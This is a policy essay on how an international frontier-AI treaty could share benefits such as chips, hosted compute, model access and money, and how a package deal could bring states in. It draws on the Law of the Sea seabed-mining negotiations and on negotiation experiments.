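A government can give another state compute by shipping it chips, running a data centre on its behalf, or paying a cloud company to reserve time for its users. Dennis and colleagues think large-scale chip shipments are unlikely, because leading states want to accumulate chips and control who has them. They consider it more practical for several states to pay for a common pool of compute, much as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN, or for a donor to subsidise cloud time for particular developers. The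 United States, Britain and the European Union have public programmes of this kind, but most of the compute goes to users in rich countries.

Suppliers can withhold AI chips because so few companies make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares AI chips with the equipment and materials that nuclear exporters control. Each of those nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied economies. Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024. A year later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) also described the supply chain as narrow but noted that China had begun to produce notable AI chips of its own. A treaty without China would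 therefore have less leverage over other non-members, which could try to buy chips from China.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) calls denying compute to particular countries "negative redistribution" and deliberately providing it "positive redistribution". A treaty could do both by promising chips to its parties and refusing them to everyone else.

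Taking compute back is easy if the giver hosts it, since the cloud company only has to close an account. Chips in another country's data centre are much harder to recover. Belfield argues that the supplier still keeps some influence, because chips fall behind within years or even months and a developer needs each new generation to stay competitive. He also describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a signed certificate from the supplier. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that it would take another two to five years to develop versions of such controls that could resist a capable government trying to break them in secret.

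Compute is the benefit most likely to spread frontier capability, because the same chips can run a hospital's translation service or train a dangerous model. But training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods. A host that connects its chips with slow links can therefore offer a state plenty of capacity to run models but very little to train them. Belfield suggests that exporters might sell chips with such limits to countries they would not trust with ordinary chips.

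Dennis and colleagues warn that moving compute away from leading developers could slow progress at the frontier, which might delay benefits for everyone, including the recipients. If a treaty forbids the largest training runs, however, some of the leaders' chips lose their most valuable use, so the leaders give up less by lending them to other states.

### What 10,000 hosted chips would cost and do

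Suppose a treaty gives a state of 40 million people the use of 10,000 chips in a foreign data centre, each equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI hardware. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,250 each. Chip prices change quickly, so calculations based on that figure are only order-of-magnitude estimates for 2026.

The chips would cost about $313 million. If the building, network and staff add another 50%, and everything lasts four years, that comes to about $117 million a year. Electricity adds about $10 million a year, assuming each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is roughly $127 million a year, or a little over $3 per inhabitant.

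The state could use this allocation to run models for its public services and companies. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. If a model uses 40 billion parameters per token and each chip reaches 10% of its rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips would together produce about a trillion tokens a day, or some 20,000 words per inhabitant. That is ample for conversation, but software agents that work for hours at a time could use it up much sooner.

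The state could also train models if the host allowed it. The table assumes that the chips reach 40% of their rated speed in training.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, above which training is banned | 10^24 | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model | 3 × 10^24 | 9 days |
| Level at which the EU presumes systemic risk | 10^25 | 29 days |
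| GPT-4, as Belfield estimates it | 2 × 10^25 | 59 days |
| Level at which a 2023 US order required developers to report | 10^26 | 293 days |

This allocation would not put the state at the frontier. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for a single leading training run could cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. But the state could reach the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues within three days, or in a month with only a tenth of the allocation. A treaty that shares compute on this scale would have to regulate how recipients use the chips as well as how many they get.

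### Access to models

A company that gives access keeps the model on its own computers and lets people in another country use it through an application or an interface that connects their software to the model. A government could pay part of the bill, or the company could charge less in poorer countries. According to Dennis and colleagues, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. A month of moderate use through Anthropic's interface cost about $18, or about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per token were falling quickly, so the same quality of service probably costs less now.

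Subsidies have been small compared with the cost of hosting compute. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology. Users in rich countries can exploit lower prices meant for poorer ones by disguising their location.

The same trick lets some individuals get around a ban on users in non-party states, but a provider can still refuse to serve those states' governments and large firms. It can also withdraw access overnight, or be ordered to, as in June 2026. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) paper addressed to the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" for this reason. It recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses, which would require a supplier to maintain service.

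Sharing this kind of access spreads less capability than sharing chips. The provider can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and limit how far customers modify the model. A customer might still use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research, but could not easily copy it or train a successor.

Models built for particular purposes have fewer dangerous uses than general ones. Dennis and colleagues favour applications in health care, farming and public services, and think donors could start paying for them immediately. Such models can also help people whom the leading systems serve badly, since most of those systems work best in English. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which draws on an expert workshop, proposed that India use its public supercomputers to host multilingual models, provide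 compute credits and train government teams from partner countries. It also suggested borrowing from medicine, where companies pool patents or license them on easier terms in poorer countries.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in every country can download them, whether or not their governments have joined a treaty. Dennis and colleagues report that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded publicly available models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Publication may do a lot of good, but it gives no government a reason to sign, and nobody can undo it. A developer could instead give weights to the treaty's parties in confidence, but every recipient would have to keep them secure, because one leak would make them available to outsiders too.

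The Oxford post proposed that the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 commit its signatories to open-weight models, with safety standards from the start. The proposal concerns small, efficient models, and for those it fits the framework by Adan and colleagues. Extending it to frontier models would conflict with the framework's third pillar, the prevention of dangerous spread.

A promise of any kind of access is worth little to a country if markets would bring it cheap models anyway. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously, since free versions of leading models were already available in most countries when they wrote. But a guarantee that nobody will cut off the service could still benefit a country that can already buy it.

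### Money

Cash is the most flexible benefit because a government can spend it on AI or on something it needs more, such as electricity or clinics. That flexibility matters because cheap models or free chips would do little for people without an internet connection. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and only 37% of the population of sub-Saharan Africa was online in 2023.

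The money could come from companies or from governments. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2019, an AI company would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world economic output. Companies might find this easier to promise before they have the profits. OpenAI began with a similar idea, capping investors' returns and giving the excess to its non-profit parent, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues doubt that companies will voluntarily share on a large scale, because directors have duties to shareholders.

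Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend the proceeds abroad, but their record on foreign aid gives recipients reason to be sceptical. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Alternatively, a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Its income would rise if the companies prospered, so it would have more to pay out when AI was disrupting other countries' economies most.

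If a treaty succeeds in limiting frontier development, it could reduce the companies' profits. A profit share or dividend would then pay recipients less even while they were complying with the treaty. States that make immediate concessions would probably prefer a fixed contribution from governments to a share of profits that may never arrive.

Money is easy to withhold from non-parties, and a giver can stop future payments but can rarely recover past ones. Money spreads frontier capability only if the recipient spends it on frontier development. It can also fail to help the people it is meant for. Direct payments to individuals mean foreigners decide how to allocate resources inside a country, while payments to governments raise concerns about transparency and political interference.

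### How the benefits compare

No treaty has yet used any of these benefits as an incentive to limit AI, so the table's entries on withholding, withdrawal and spread are mostly inferred from how each benefit works.

| Benefit | Who would give it to whom | Main cost | Can the giver withhold it from non-parties? | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread frontier capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
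| Chips delivered abroad | Chipmakers and exporting states, to governments or firms | About $31,000 per H100 in 2025, plus buildings and power | Yes, if all the main producers cooperate | Barely, but the chips soon become outdated | Yes, if the recipient can connect enough of them |
| Hosted compute or cloud time | Cloud companies, paid by a government or fund, to a state's developers | About $127 million a year for 10,000 chips | Yes | Yes, immediately | Less, if the host checks their use or slows the links between chips |
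| Access through a provider | AI companies, to users in a state | Running costs and lost revenue | Mostly | Yes, immediately | A little, through misuse |
| Models for particular purposes | Donors and developers, to public services | Development grants | Only if a provider hosts them | Only if a provider hosts them | Very little |
| Model weights | A developer, to anyone who obtains a copy | Lost sales | Not after publication | No | Yes, permanently |
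| Money | Companies or governments, to a fund, a state or individuals | The sum paid | Yes | Future payments only | Only if spent on frontier AI |

Hosted compute and provider access suit suppliers best, because a supplier can reward parties, exclude outsiders and cut off access if something goes wrong. For a recipient, the supplier's power to cut off access is the main drawback. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier could threaten to cut off a dependent state unless it adopted an unrelated policy. A state that wants to control its own technology would rather have chips on its own soil or a copy of the model's weights, which suppliers are most afraid to give.

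A treaty could narrow this gap by limiting the grounds for withdrawal. The supplier might have to keep supplying until a body it does not control found a breach, and then give notice so that the recipient could move its services elsewhere. ECFR's continuity clauses are a step in this direction. The supplier would lose some of its power over the recipient and would have to keep serving a recipient suspected of cheating while the body deliberated. That seems reasonable for a service that a country's hospitals use, but it might be too dangerous for a large block of training compute, where the treaty could allow immediate suspension.

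No single benefit is worth much without others. A country with chips but no engineers cannot use them well, and engineers often leave. Only about one in five of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there in 2022, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that a proposed international body to develop and distribute AI would also need to build education, infrastructure and local businesses, at great expense, and even then might not promote development effectively. An offer of access alone may therefore disappoint the country that accepts it, even if the supplier considers it generous.

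### What the treaty proposals offer and who decides

Several researchers have drafted or outlined whole treaties. Two of these treaties, one by Belfield and one by Scher and colleagues, would give states the right to obtain chips if they follow the rules. The proposals are much vaguer about gifts, subsidies or shares of income.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency (IAIA), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to promote access and benefit sharing and to develop and monitor safeguards. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to "states which have not been determined to be compliant with IAIA safeguards". This agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose parties may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. Compliant states could buy chips at the market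 price. The agency would help decide which states complied, but the few economies that make the chips would have to carry out the decision. Belfield expects the agency to begin with US allies and without China, though he argues that the scheme would at least offer China a way out of export controls if others could verify its assurances.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aims to prevent superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto proposals from the treaty's technical body. Other states could join the council later. Sales of AI chips between parties would have a "presumption of approval", and sales to everyone else a "presumption of denial". Sales of chipmaking equipment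 would need the council's unanimous approval even between parties, because a state could use the treaty to build up its own industry and then leave.

The preamble refers to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems", but the articles on the council, training limits, chips and monitoring allot no state a quantity of compute, model access or money. Scher and colleagues treat permission to own and use AI chips as the incentive to join. They point out a gap in this incentive, since their draft would not by itself stop non-parties from renting monitored chips in member states. The treaty could ban such rentals, but this would also cut non-parties off from ordinary services.

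For a mid-sized state, the rules on training may matter more than those on sales. Every training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Ten thousand H100s would exceed that threshold in under an hour. Either power could therefore stop a government from training a model for its own languages, even if the run stayed far below the ban at 10^24. The council could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, which might raise prices for everyone.

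*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with less central control. National AI safety institutes would examine models above a compute threshold during development, and governments would have to pause any that the institutes found unacceptably dangerous. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. The treaty's listed provisions do not cover benefit sharing, although the paper concludes that benefit sharing and trade are the most promising incentives for joining. A state without a safety institute would have little influence over the threshold. The paper mentions a proposal for regional institutes that could help such states, but does not include it in the treaty's terms.

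*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) gives benefit sharing a one-sentence article, in which each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" so that the benefits of safe AI reach the whole world. The article creates a duty to work on such measures but doesn't name an amount, a deadline or a responsible body. A party might therefore be able to claim that it had complied after attending meetings for years and contributing nothing.

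Joint ownership of an AI project would settle more of the question of how benefits are shared. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international institution that would develop advanced AI for its member states, with benefit sharing written into its governance. Members could use its systems once the consortium had verified that the systems were safe. The profits would require "equitable economic distribution", though members would still have to agree on what is equitable. The proposal would also exclude some members from the internal research, on the theory that economic benefits and greater safety would be enough to persuade them to join.

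The November 2026 paper *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* goes further on technology. It recommends "controlled cross-border flows of compute, algorithms, data, and applications" to developing countries, and cites the technology transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property as a precedent. This wording doesn't specify who would control the flows.

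A finance ministry could not use the clauses quoted here to estimate what its country would gain by joining. The drafts specify restrictions far more exactly, stating limits in operations and numbers of chips. This imbalance is understandable because the drafts are mainly meant to ensure safety, and a treaty could leave the amounts of any benefits to later negotiations. But a government that joined on these terms would accept specific limits without knowing how much it would receive in return.

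### Whether sharing feeds proliferation

The main objection to benefit sharing is that it could spread the dangers a treaty is supposed to contain. Wider access gives more people the chance to use AI for cyberattacks, surveillance or biological weapons, and the harm would cross borders. Dennis and colleagues add that poorer countries might suffer most because they have fewer resources to respond. More compute in more places also means more developers, who may cut back on safety testing to keep up with each other. Sastry and colleagues note that coordination could become harder if many states had large amounts of compute.

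Technical progress makes the objection stronger over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a set of chips too small to train a dangerous model when a treaty was signed could do as much three years later as a set 27 times larger could at signing. Their draft also restricts research on better training methods, to try to prevent this. A treaty without such restrictions would have to tighten its rules on shared compute repeatedly, and recipients would see this as taking back what they had received.

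Supporters of sharing answer that restraint without it would lock in the current ranking of states. A limit on training stops other states from catching up, while the leaders keep their models, chips and expertise. Supporters usually cite the NPT as a warning. Dennis and colleagues observe that states without nuclear weapons accepted its restrictions for the sake of global security, but that the resulting inequality has become increasingly contentious. Belfield concedes that critics could make the same complaint about his chip agreement, and thinks large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

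The complaint is most persuasive when the leading states create the scarcity themselves. Dennis and colleagues imagine governments that restrict trade in technology the market would otherwise have spread, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for an agreement that preserves their lead. The recipient would be bargaining for something it could have bought before the restrictions. Agreements that reward members mainly by letting them import chips are open to this criticism, though their defenders can reply that unrestricted sales were never safe.

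Denying access can also encourage proliferation. Belfield acknowledges that controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need less compute. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was fairly small and that independent supply chains were years away, but a treaty meant to last for decades cannot rely on either remaining true.

Much of the argument is about which benefits to share. The objection to sharing is strong for published frontier weights and large, unsupervised clusters of chips, moderate for supervised access to a general model, and weak for money, electricity, internet connections or a model that diagnoses crop disease. A treaty could therefore offer a great deal without sharing the most dangerous technology.

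Such an offer would not change the ranking of states. Subsidised access makes a country richer and perhaps healthier, but its government remains a customer. States that mainly want development might accept that. India, which claims the right to develop its own models, probably would not, and no amount of safe benefits would fully answer its objection. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that companies and governments develop and govern AI within existing imbalances of power, and that the rivalry between the United States and China affects who receives its benefits.

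The leaders could offer such states a part in the decisions without spreading any capability. Dennis and colleagues call this "sharing governance". A country barred from training a frontier model might find the limit easier to accept if it had a vote on where the limit stood, which models were safe to release and when a supplier could cut off a customer. The leading states would give up some control rather than chips or money. That could be the harder concession for the United States and China, which would each have a veto under the MIRI draft.

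## Settling several issues in one package

A state that finds an AI treaty's benefits too small may still sign if the treaty gives it something it wants on another subject, such as trade. A package deal, which political scientists call issue linkage, settles several issues together so that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. One of the most ambitious attempts was the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which lasted from 1973 to 1982. The resulting treaty has about 170 parties, but the United States, home to several of the companies best placed to mine the deep seabed, has never joined.

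### How linkage can create a deal or destroy one

Linking issues works when states value them differently. Suppose a state that leads in AI wants to inspect its follower's data centres, and the follower wants to buy the leader's chips. The table shows what each side would gain or lose compared with no deal.

| Terms | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | +6 | −2 | 4 |
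| Chip sales only | −3 | +5 | 2 |
| Inspections and chip sales | +3 | +3 | 6 |
| Compulsory technology transfer only | −4 | +5 | 1 |
| All three | −1 | +8 | 7 |

The follower would refuse a deal that only required it to accept inspections, and the leader would refuse one that only required it to sell chips. If they trade one for the other, each ends up 3 better off. A swap like this works whenever each side gains more from the concession it receives than it loses from the one it makes.

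Now suppose the follower also asks for the leader's technology. The total rises from 6 to 7, but the leader is worse off than with no deal, so it rejects the whole package. The follower could drop the demand or pay the leader more than 1 to accept it.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) used international cases to show that adding issues can create or enlarge the range of deals that everyone would accept, but can also shrink or eliminate it. A powerful side can also link issues to extract a one-sided gain, for instance by threatening to cut off trade. Sebenius applied the same analysis to adding and removing parties. He warned that complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the resources needed to gather information can make the analysis unreliable.

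An all-or-nothing package also fails if any part of it fails. If each of five issues has a 90% chance of being settled, and the chances are independent, all five succeed only 59% of the time. Linking the issues has to improve the odds of settling each one enough to make up for this.

### What states wanted from the law of the sea

For centuries, coastal states had controlled a narrow strip of water, usually three nautical miles wide, and the sea beyond it was open to everyone. By the 1960s many coastal states wanted control over fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles out. The United States, the Soviet Union and other maritime powers wanted their warships, submarines and merchant ships to keep moving freely. They worried that wider territorial waters would give coastal states control over more than 100 straits.

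Developing states, negotiating as the Group of 77, wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed, which lies beyond any state's jurisdiction. The United Nations' *Mineral resources* recounts that Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, had proposed in 1967 that the UN treat this area as the common heritage of humankind. Interest centred on manganese nodules, lumps of rock that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt.

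*The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) describes how states disagreed from the early 1970s about who should mine the nodules. Some industrialised states wanted national companies to do all the mining under licences from a weak international body. They also wanted no limits on production and an effective veto for themselves. The Group of 77 wanted an international authority, in which each state had one vote, to do all the mining through its own company. Australia and Canada, which exported the same metals from mines on land, wanted protection from the new competition.

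The conference linked these disputes on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. Coastal states got territorial waters of 12 nautical miles and economic zones of 200. Maritime powers got a right of passage through straits, and developing states got an international seabed regime. The Convention also barred reservations unless it expressly allowed them, so a state could not join while rejecting the chapters it disliked. Since 1975, the chairs of the main committees had set out the bargain in a single negotiating text.

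### The terms for seabed mining

In April 1976, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed the main compromise on mining, a parallel system in which both companies and the international authority could mine. Each company would submit two sites. The authority would choose one to mine itself or offer to developing countries, and the company would mine the other. Because a company wouldn't know which site it would keep, it had good reason to submit two of equal value, like a child who cuts a cake knowing that another child will choose the first piece.

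The next draft included a version of this plan. Washington liked it, western European states and Japan were less enthusiastic, and the Group of 77 rejected it. Many developing states thought it conceded too much, because the authority could do little with a site without money and technology. So in September, Kissinger offered to help finance the authority's mining company and to accept provisions on technology transfer. At about this time, according to Nandan and colleagues, negotiators also first raised the idea of a later conference to review the mining rules.

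The 1982 Convention included all of this. Its International Seabed Authority would have a mining arm called the Enterprise. States would lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee its loans for the other half. Companies would have to sell the Enterprise their mining technology on commercial terms if it couldn't buy equivalent technology on the open market. A ceiling on seabed production would protect mines on land.

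A company would pay $500,000 to apply and at least $1 million a year under its contract. Once production began, it could choose to pay 5% of the value of its processed metals, rising to 12% after ten years. Alternatively, it could pay 2% of that value, later 4%, plus between 35% and 70% of the profits attributed to mining, depending on how profitable the project was.

### How a cost model gave both sides common figures

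Delegates had to set these payments for an industry that did not exist. Developing states suspected that companies were understating their likely profits, and rich states relied heavily on the companies for information. A team led by J. D. Nyhart at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published a computer model of a deep-sea mining project in 1978. Users could enter proposed fees, costs and metal prices to see how they would affect the project's return.

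Roger Fisher and William Ury describe the effect in their negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. India, speaking for developing states, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. The model showed that the fee would make mining almost impossible, because companies would have to pay it about five years before they earned any revenue. If a company needs a return of 15% a year, for example, $60 million paid five years early has to bring in about $121 million. The model also showed the Americans that a mine could afford some initial fee, and both sides changed their positions.

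A share of profits costs a company little until it makes money, so developing states could ask for more if they accepted later payment. Both schedules in the Convention reflect this by charging established mines more than new ones.

Sebenius (1981), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four negotiations that used analytic models. He concluded that a model that seems independent and credible can help negotiators find joint gains and let an adversary leave an entrenched position without "conceding". Such a model may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values clash. At the Law of the Sea conference, for example, no calculation of profits could determine whether an international company should mine the seabed.

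Nyhart and Dauer later reviewed the use of such models in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention* (1986). They note that many parties to the Law of the Sea talks used the model, and that "what if" questions let negotiators explore more solutions. But they warn that a model's assumptions can be hidden, and that negotiators may feel little commitment to results from a model they did not help to build. Nyhart had helped to develop the technique he was assessing. He and Dauer presented their analysis as theoretical and did not claim to prove that models improve agreements.

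### The 1982 vote and the 1994 revision

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, and his administration soon announced a review of the nearly finished text. The administration objected to the production ceiling, the compulsory sale of technology and the weak American influence over the Authority's decisions. It also objected that the review conference could eventually impose amendments on the United States without the Senate's consent. Negotiators added protections for companies that had already invested, but these did not satisfy the administration.

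The United States asked for a vote on 30 April 1982, and the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The abstainers included Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The larger package had given more states something to oppose. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against the Convention, but seabed mining was not their main complaint. Turkey and Venezuela were concerned about maritime boundaries, and Israel objected to the status given to the Palestine Liberation Organization.

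The United States lost less by refusing than the all-or-nothing rule implied. It had begun enforcing a 200-mile fishing zone in 1977, five years before the vote. In 1983 Reagan proclaimed a 200-mile economic zone and accepted the Convention's navigation rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States claimed most of what it had wanted from the package without accepting the mining terms, and other states had no practical way to withhold those gains.

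Congress had also given the United States another way to mine. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 let the government license American companies in international waters. Broadus and Hoagland (1984), in *Conflict Resolution*, described states and companies manoeuvring for mine sites both under the Convention and outside it.

Critics had predicted that the scheme would discourage investors. *Investments in Deep Sea Mining*, written during the conference, argued that mining was unlikely to occur under the proposed rules and urged the negotiators to fix them. But in 1968, UN Secretary-General U Thant had already reported that most people in the business considered the nodules' economic potential highly uncertain, perhaps for one or two decades. Metal prices later disappointed investors too, so mining might not have begun even under terms more favorable to them.

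UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar opened informal talks on the mining rules in 1990. In July 1994, the General Assembly adopted an agreement that overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict. It removed the compulsory technology transfer and the subsidies for the Enterprise, which would now begin mining through joint ventures. It also abolished the production ceiling and the $1 million annual fee, and replaced the detailed payment schedules with general principles. New voting rules let groups of states with particular interests block decisions in the Authority's governing council, where the agreement guaranteed the United States a seat.

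The revision brought in most of the industrialised states that had stayed out, including Germany and Britain. Nandan and colleagues therefore treat it as the solution to the dispute, though Nandan was not a neutral observer because he had chaired the group that negotiated it. Developing states kept the principle of common heritage but gave up many of the terms that were supposed to make it profitable. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it or the Convention.

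### Seabed mining in 2026

The Authority still hasn't finished its rules for commercial mining. ICAS's *Moratoriums vs Mining* reports that at the Authority's 30th session, China and some Pacific island states wanted to adopt the rules quickly, while many European states wanted more time to strengthen environmental protection. Some states wanted a moratorium. Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) argue that international law requires one until scientists know more about mining's effects. States also still disagree about money. ANU's *Who governs the deep sea?* calls the distribution of mining revenue among member states a major sticking point in past negotiations.

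The United States has meanwhile returned to its 1980 law. President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits in April 2025, and in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary the next day. It asked for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of this area is already covered by exploration contracts that the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold from the Authority, so the same corporate group is seeking rights there under two rival systems.

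The company said on 9 November that it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Two conservation groups had already sued over the agency's certification of the company's exploration application. They argue that NOAA failed to publish the relevant studies, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

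Supporters of the American approach have long denied that the country needs the treaty. Groves (2012), in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, argued that domestic law and bilateral agreements already provided a legal framework, and that joining would expose American companies to an unaccountable international body. Legal 500 counters that unilateral mining undermines the Authority's exclusive jurisdiction and arguably violates customary international law. Washington has long relied on customary law for its own purposes, and Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes that it has treated the Convention as a statement of that law.

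### Experiments on agendas and voting rules

Leigh Thompson, Elizabeth Mannix and Max Bazerman tested whether a package works better than settling issues one at a time, which the history of one conference can't show. They ran the test in small groups whose members had partly conflicting interests.

In *Group negotiation* (1988), Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman varied whether groups decided by unanimity or majority rule and whether they had to follow an explicit agenda. Groups that needed unanimity were more likely to find agreements that combined their members' interests and raised the group's total. Groups with both majority rule and an explicit agenda divided resources more unequally than the others, and their members were more likely to form a coalition against another member. An explicit agenda did not by itself reduce group profits, although the researchers had expected it to.

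*Negotiation in small groups* (Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman, 1989) compared packages with sequential agendas more directly. Groups of three had to settle three issues, each with five possible levels. Groups that discussed the issues as a package were more likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements than groups that took them in sequence. Groups that took the issues in sequence and decided by majority rule did significantly worse than groups under any other combination of rules. Individuals also earned more when they had better alternatives to an agreement, as the theory of no-deal outcomes predicts.

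A likely explanation is that two members can outvote the third on each issue before anyone can trade across issues. Unanimity lets the third member hold out for compensation, and a package gives the group more ways to provide it. In an earlier working paper, Mannix and colleagues (1987) found no evidence that groups with unequal power earned less in total or formed more coalitions.

*The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation* (Weingart and Brett, 1993) found similar results for groups of four. Considering all the issues together improved outcomes and made agreement more likely. In a second study, groups that did so exchanged more information, and their members understood each other's priorities better. But members of cooperative groups overcame the limits of taking issues one at a time by returning each other's concessions, so governments that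 trust each other may have less need for a package.

The experiments involved three people discussing three issues, so they support linking a few issues among a few states much better than they support a package as large as the Law of the Sea Convention. More than 150 delegations negotiated that convention, which has hundreds of articles. Majority decisions are also weaker in diplomacy, because an outvoted state can refuse to join, while an outvoted participant in a laboratory has to accept the result. The United States stayed out of the convention after losing the vote in 1982.

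### What a package on frontier AI could contain

Nobody has negotiated a package deal on frontier AI, so the table is an inference from who controls each resource.

| Issue | Who could make a concession | Who would want it | What limits its value in a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and its chipmaking allies | China and most other states | Smuggling and China's own chip production |
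| Critical minerals | The Democratic Republic of Congo for cobalt, Chile for copper and lithium, China for refined rare earths | States that build chips and data centres | Sellers lose income if they withhold supplies |
| Data-centre sites | States with spare electricity and land, including some in the Gulf | AI and cloud companies | Companies can choose between hosts |
| Market access | The United States, the European Union, China and India | AI developers and other exporters | Trade agreements and domestic industries |
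| Limits on frontier development | The United States and China | Each other, and states that fear accidents | Other states may be unable to verify compliance |

Offering states chips in exchange for accepting safety limits seems natural, and the nuclear non-proliferation bargain is a partial model. This trade suits a state that wants AI services and has no frontier developer of its own to restrain.

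The same trade works less well between the United States and China, because each judges a concession by how it changes the gap between them. Linking issues requires some that the two countries value differently, and these may lie outside AI. In their 2025 trade truce, China suspended new controls on rare earths and the United States suspended some export restrictions. The two governments can therefore trade concessions on technology controls for access to minerals. But they may prefer to use this leverage in trade disputes, which would leave less for a safety treaty.

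Mineral producers have some bargaining power too, and Congo and South Africa have already linked their minerals to AI at the United Nations. Suneeta Kaimal, head of the Natural Resource Governance Institute, writes in a DT Next opinion article that G7 members announced 195 critical-mineral projects worth $70 billion in the first half of 2026. Producers want to process more of their ore themselves. Kaimal cites an International Energy Agency estimate that local refining could raise the value of mineral output in Latin America and the Caribbean by about 45%, but only one in three such projects in Africa has secured financing.

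A treaty could offer loans for refineries in return for secure mineral supplies and acceptance of AI safety rules. This might cost the leading AI states less than sharing advanced chips, and it would not spread AI capability. Kaimal also points to the Group of 20 as a possible forum. The chief African climate negotiator has proposed a minerals compact with it, and Britain, which will chair the group in 2027, has made AI one of its priorities.

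Minerals would complicate the bargain, however. The same copper or cobalt can go into a data centre, a battery or a missile, so a producer can't easily withhold it from AI alone. Mining also brings disputes over water, land and human rights, and the people affected would have reason to oppose a deal that ignored them. A mineral clause might therefore give states new reasons to vote against an AI treaty, as maritime boundaries did with the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982.

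### How far the seabed precedent applies

In the seabed negotiations, Kissinger offered to finance the Enterprise and accept technology transfer, but a later US government rejected these terms. Their removal in 1994 was enough to bring in Germany and Britain, but not the United States, where the Senate still had to consent. The case therefore suggests that states expected to build a future industry may reject terms that others write for it, but not that they always will.

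This pattern would probably be stronger for AI. The disputed nodules lay outside every state's territory, so other governments could refuse to recognise a company's right to them. American and Chinese developers hold their chips and model weights at home, where their ownership does not depend on recognition by a majority at the United Nations. A treaty could make those developers transfer technology or pay a large share of their profits only if their own governments consented. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes American consent to such terms unlikely at present.

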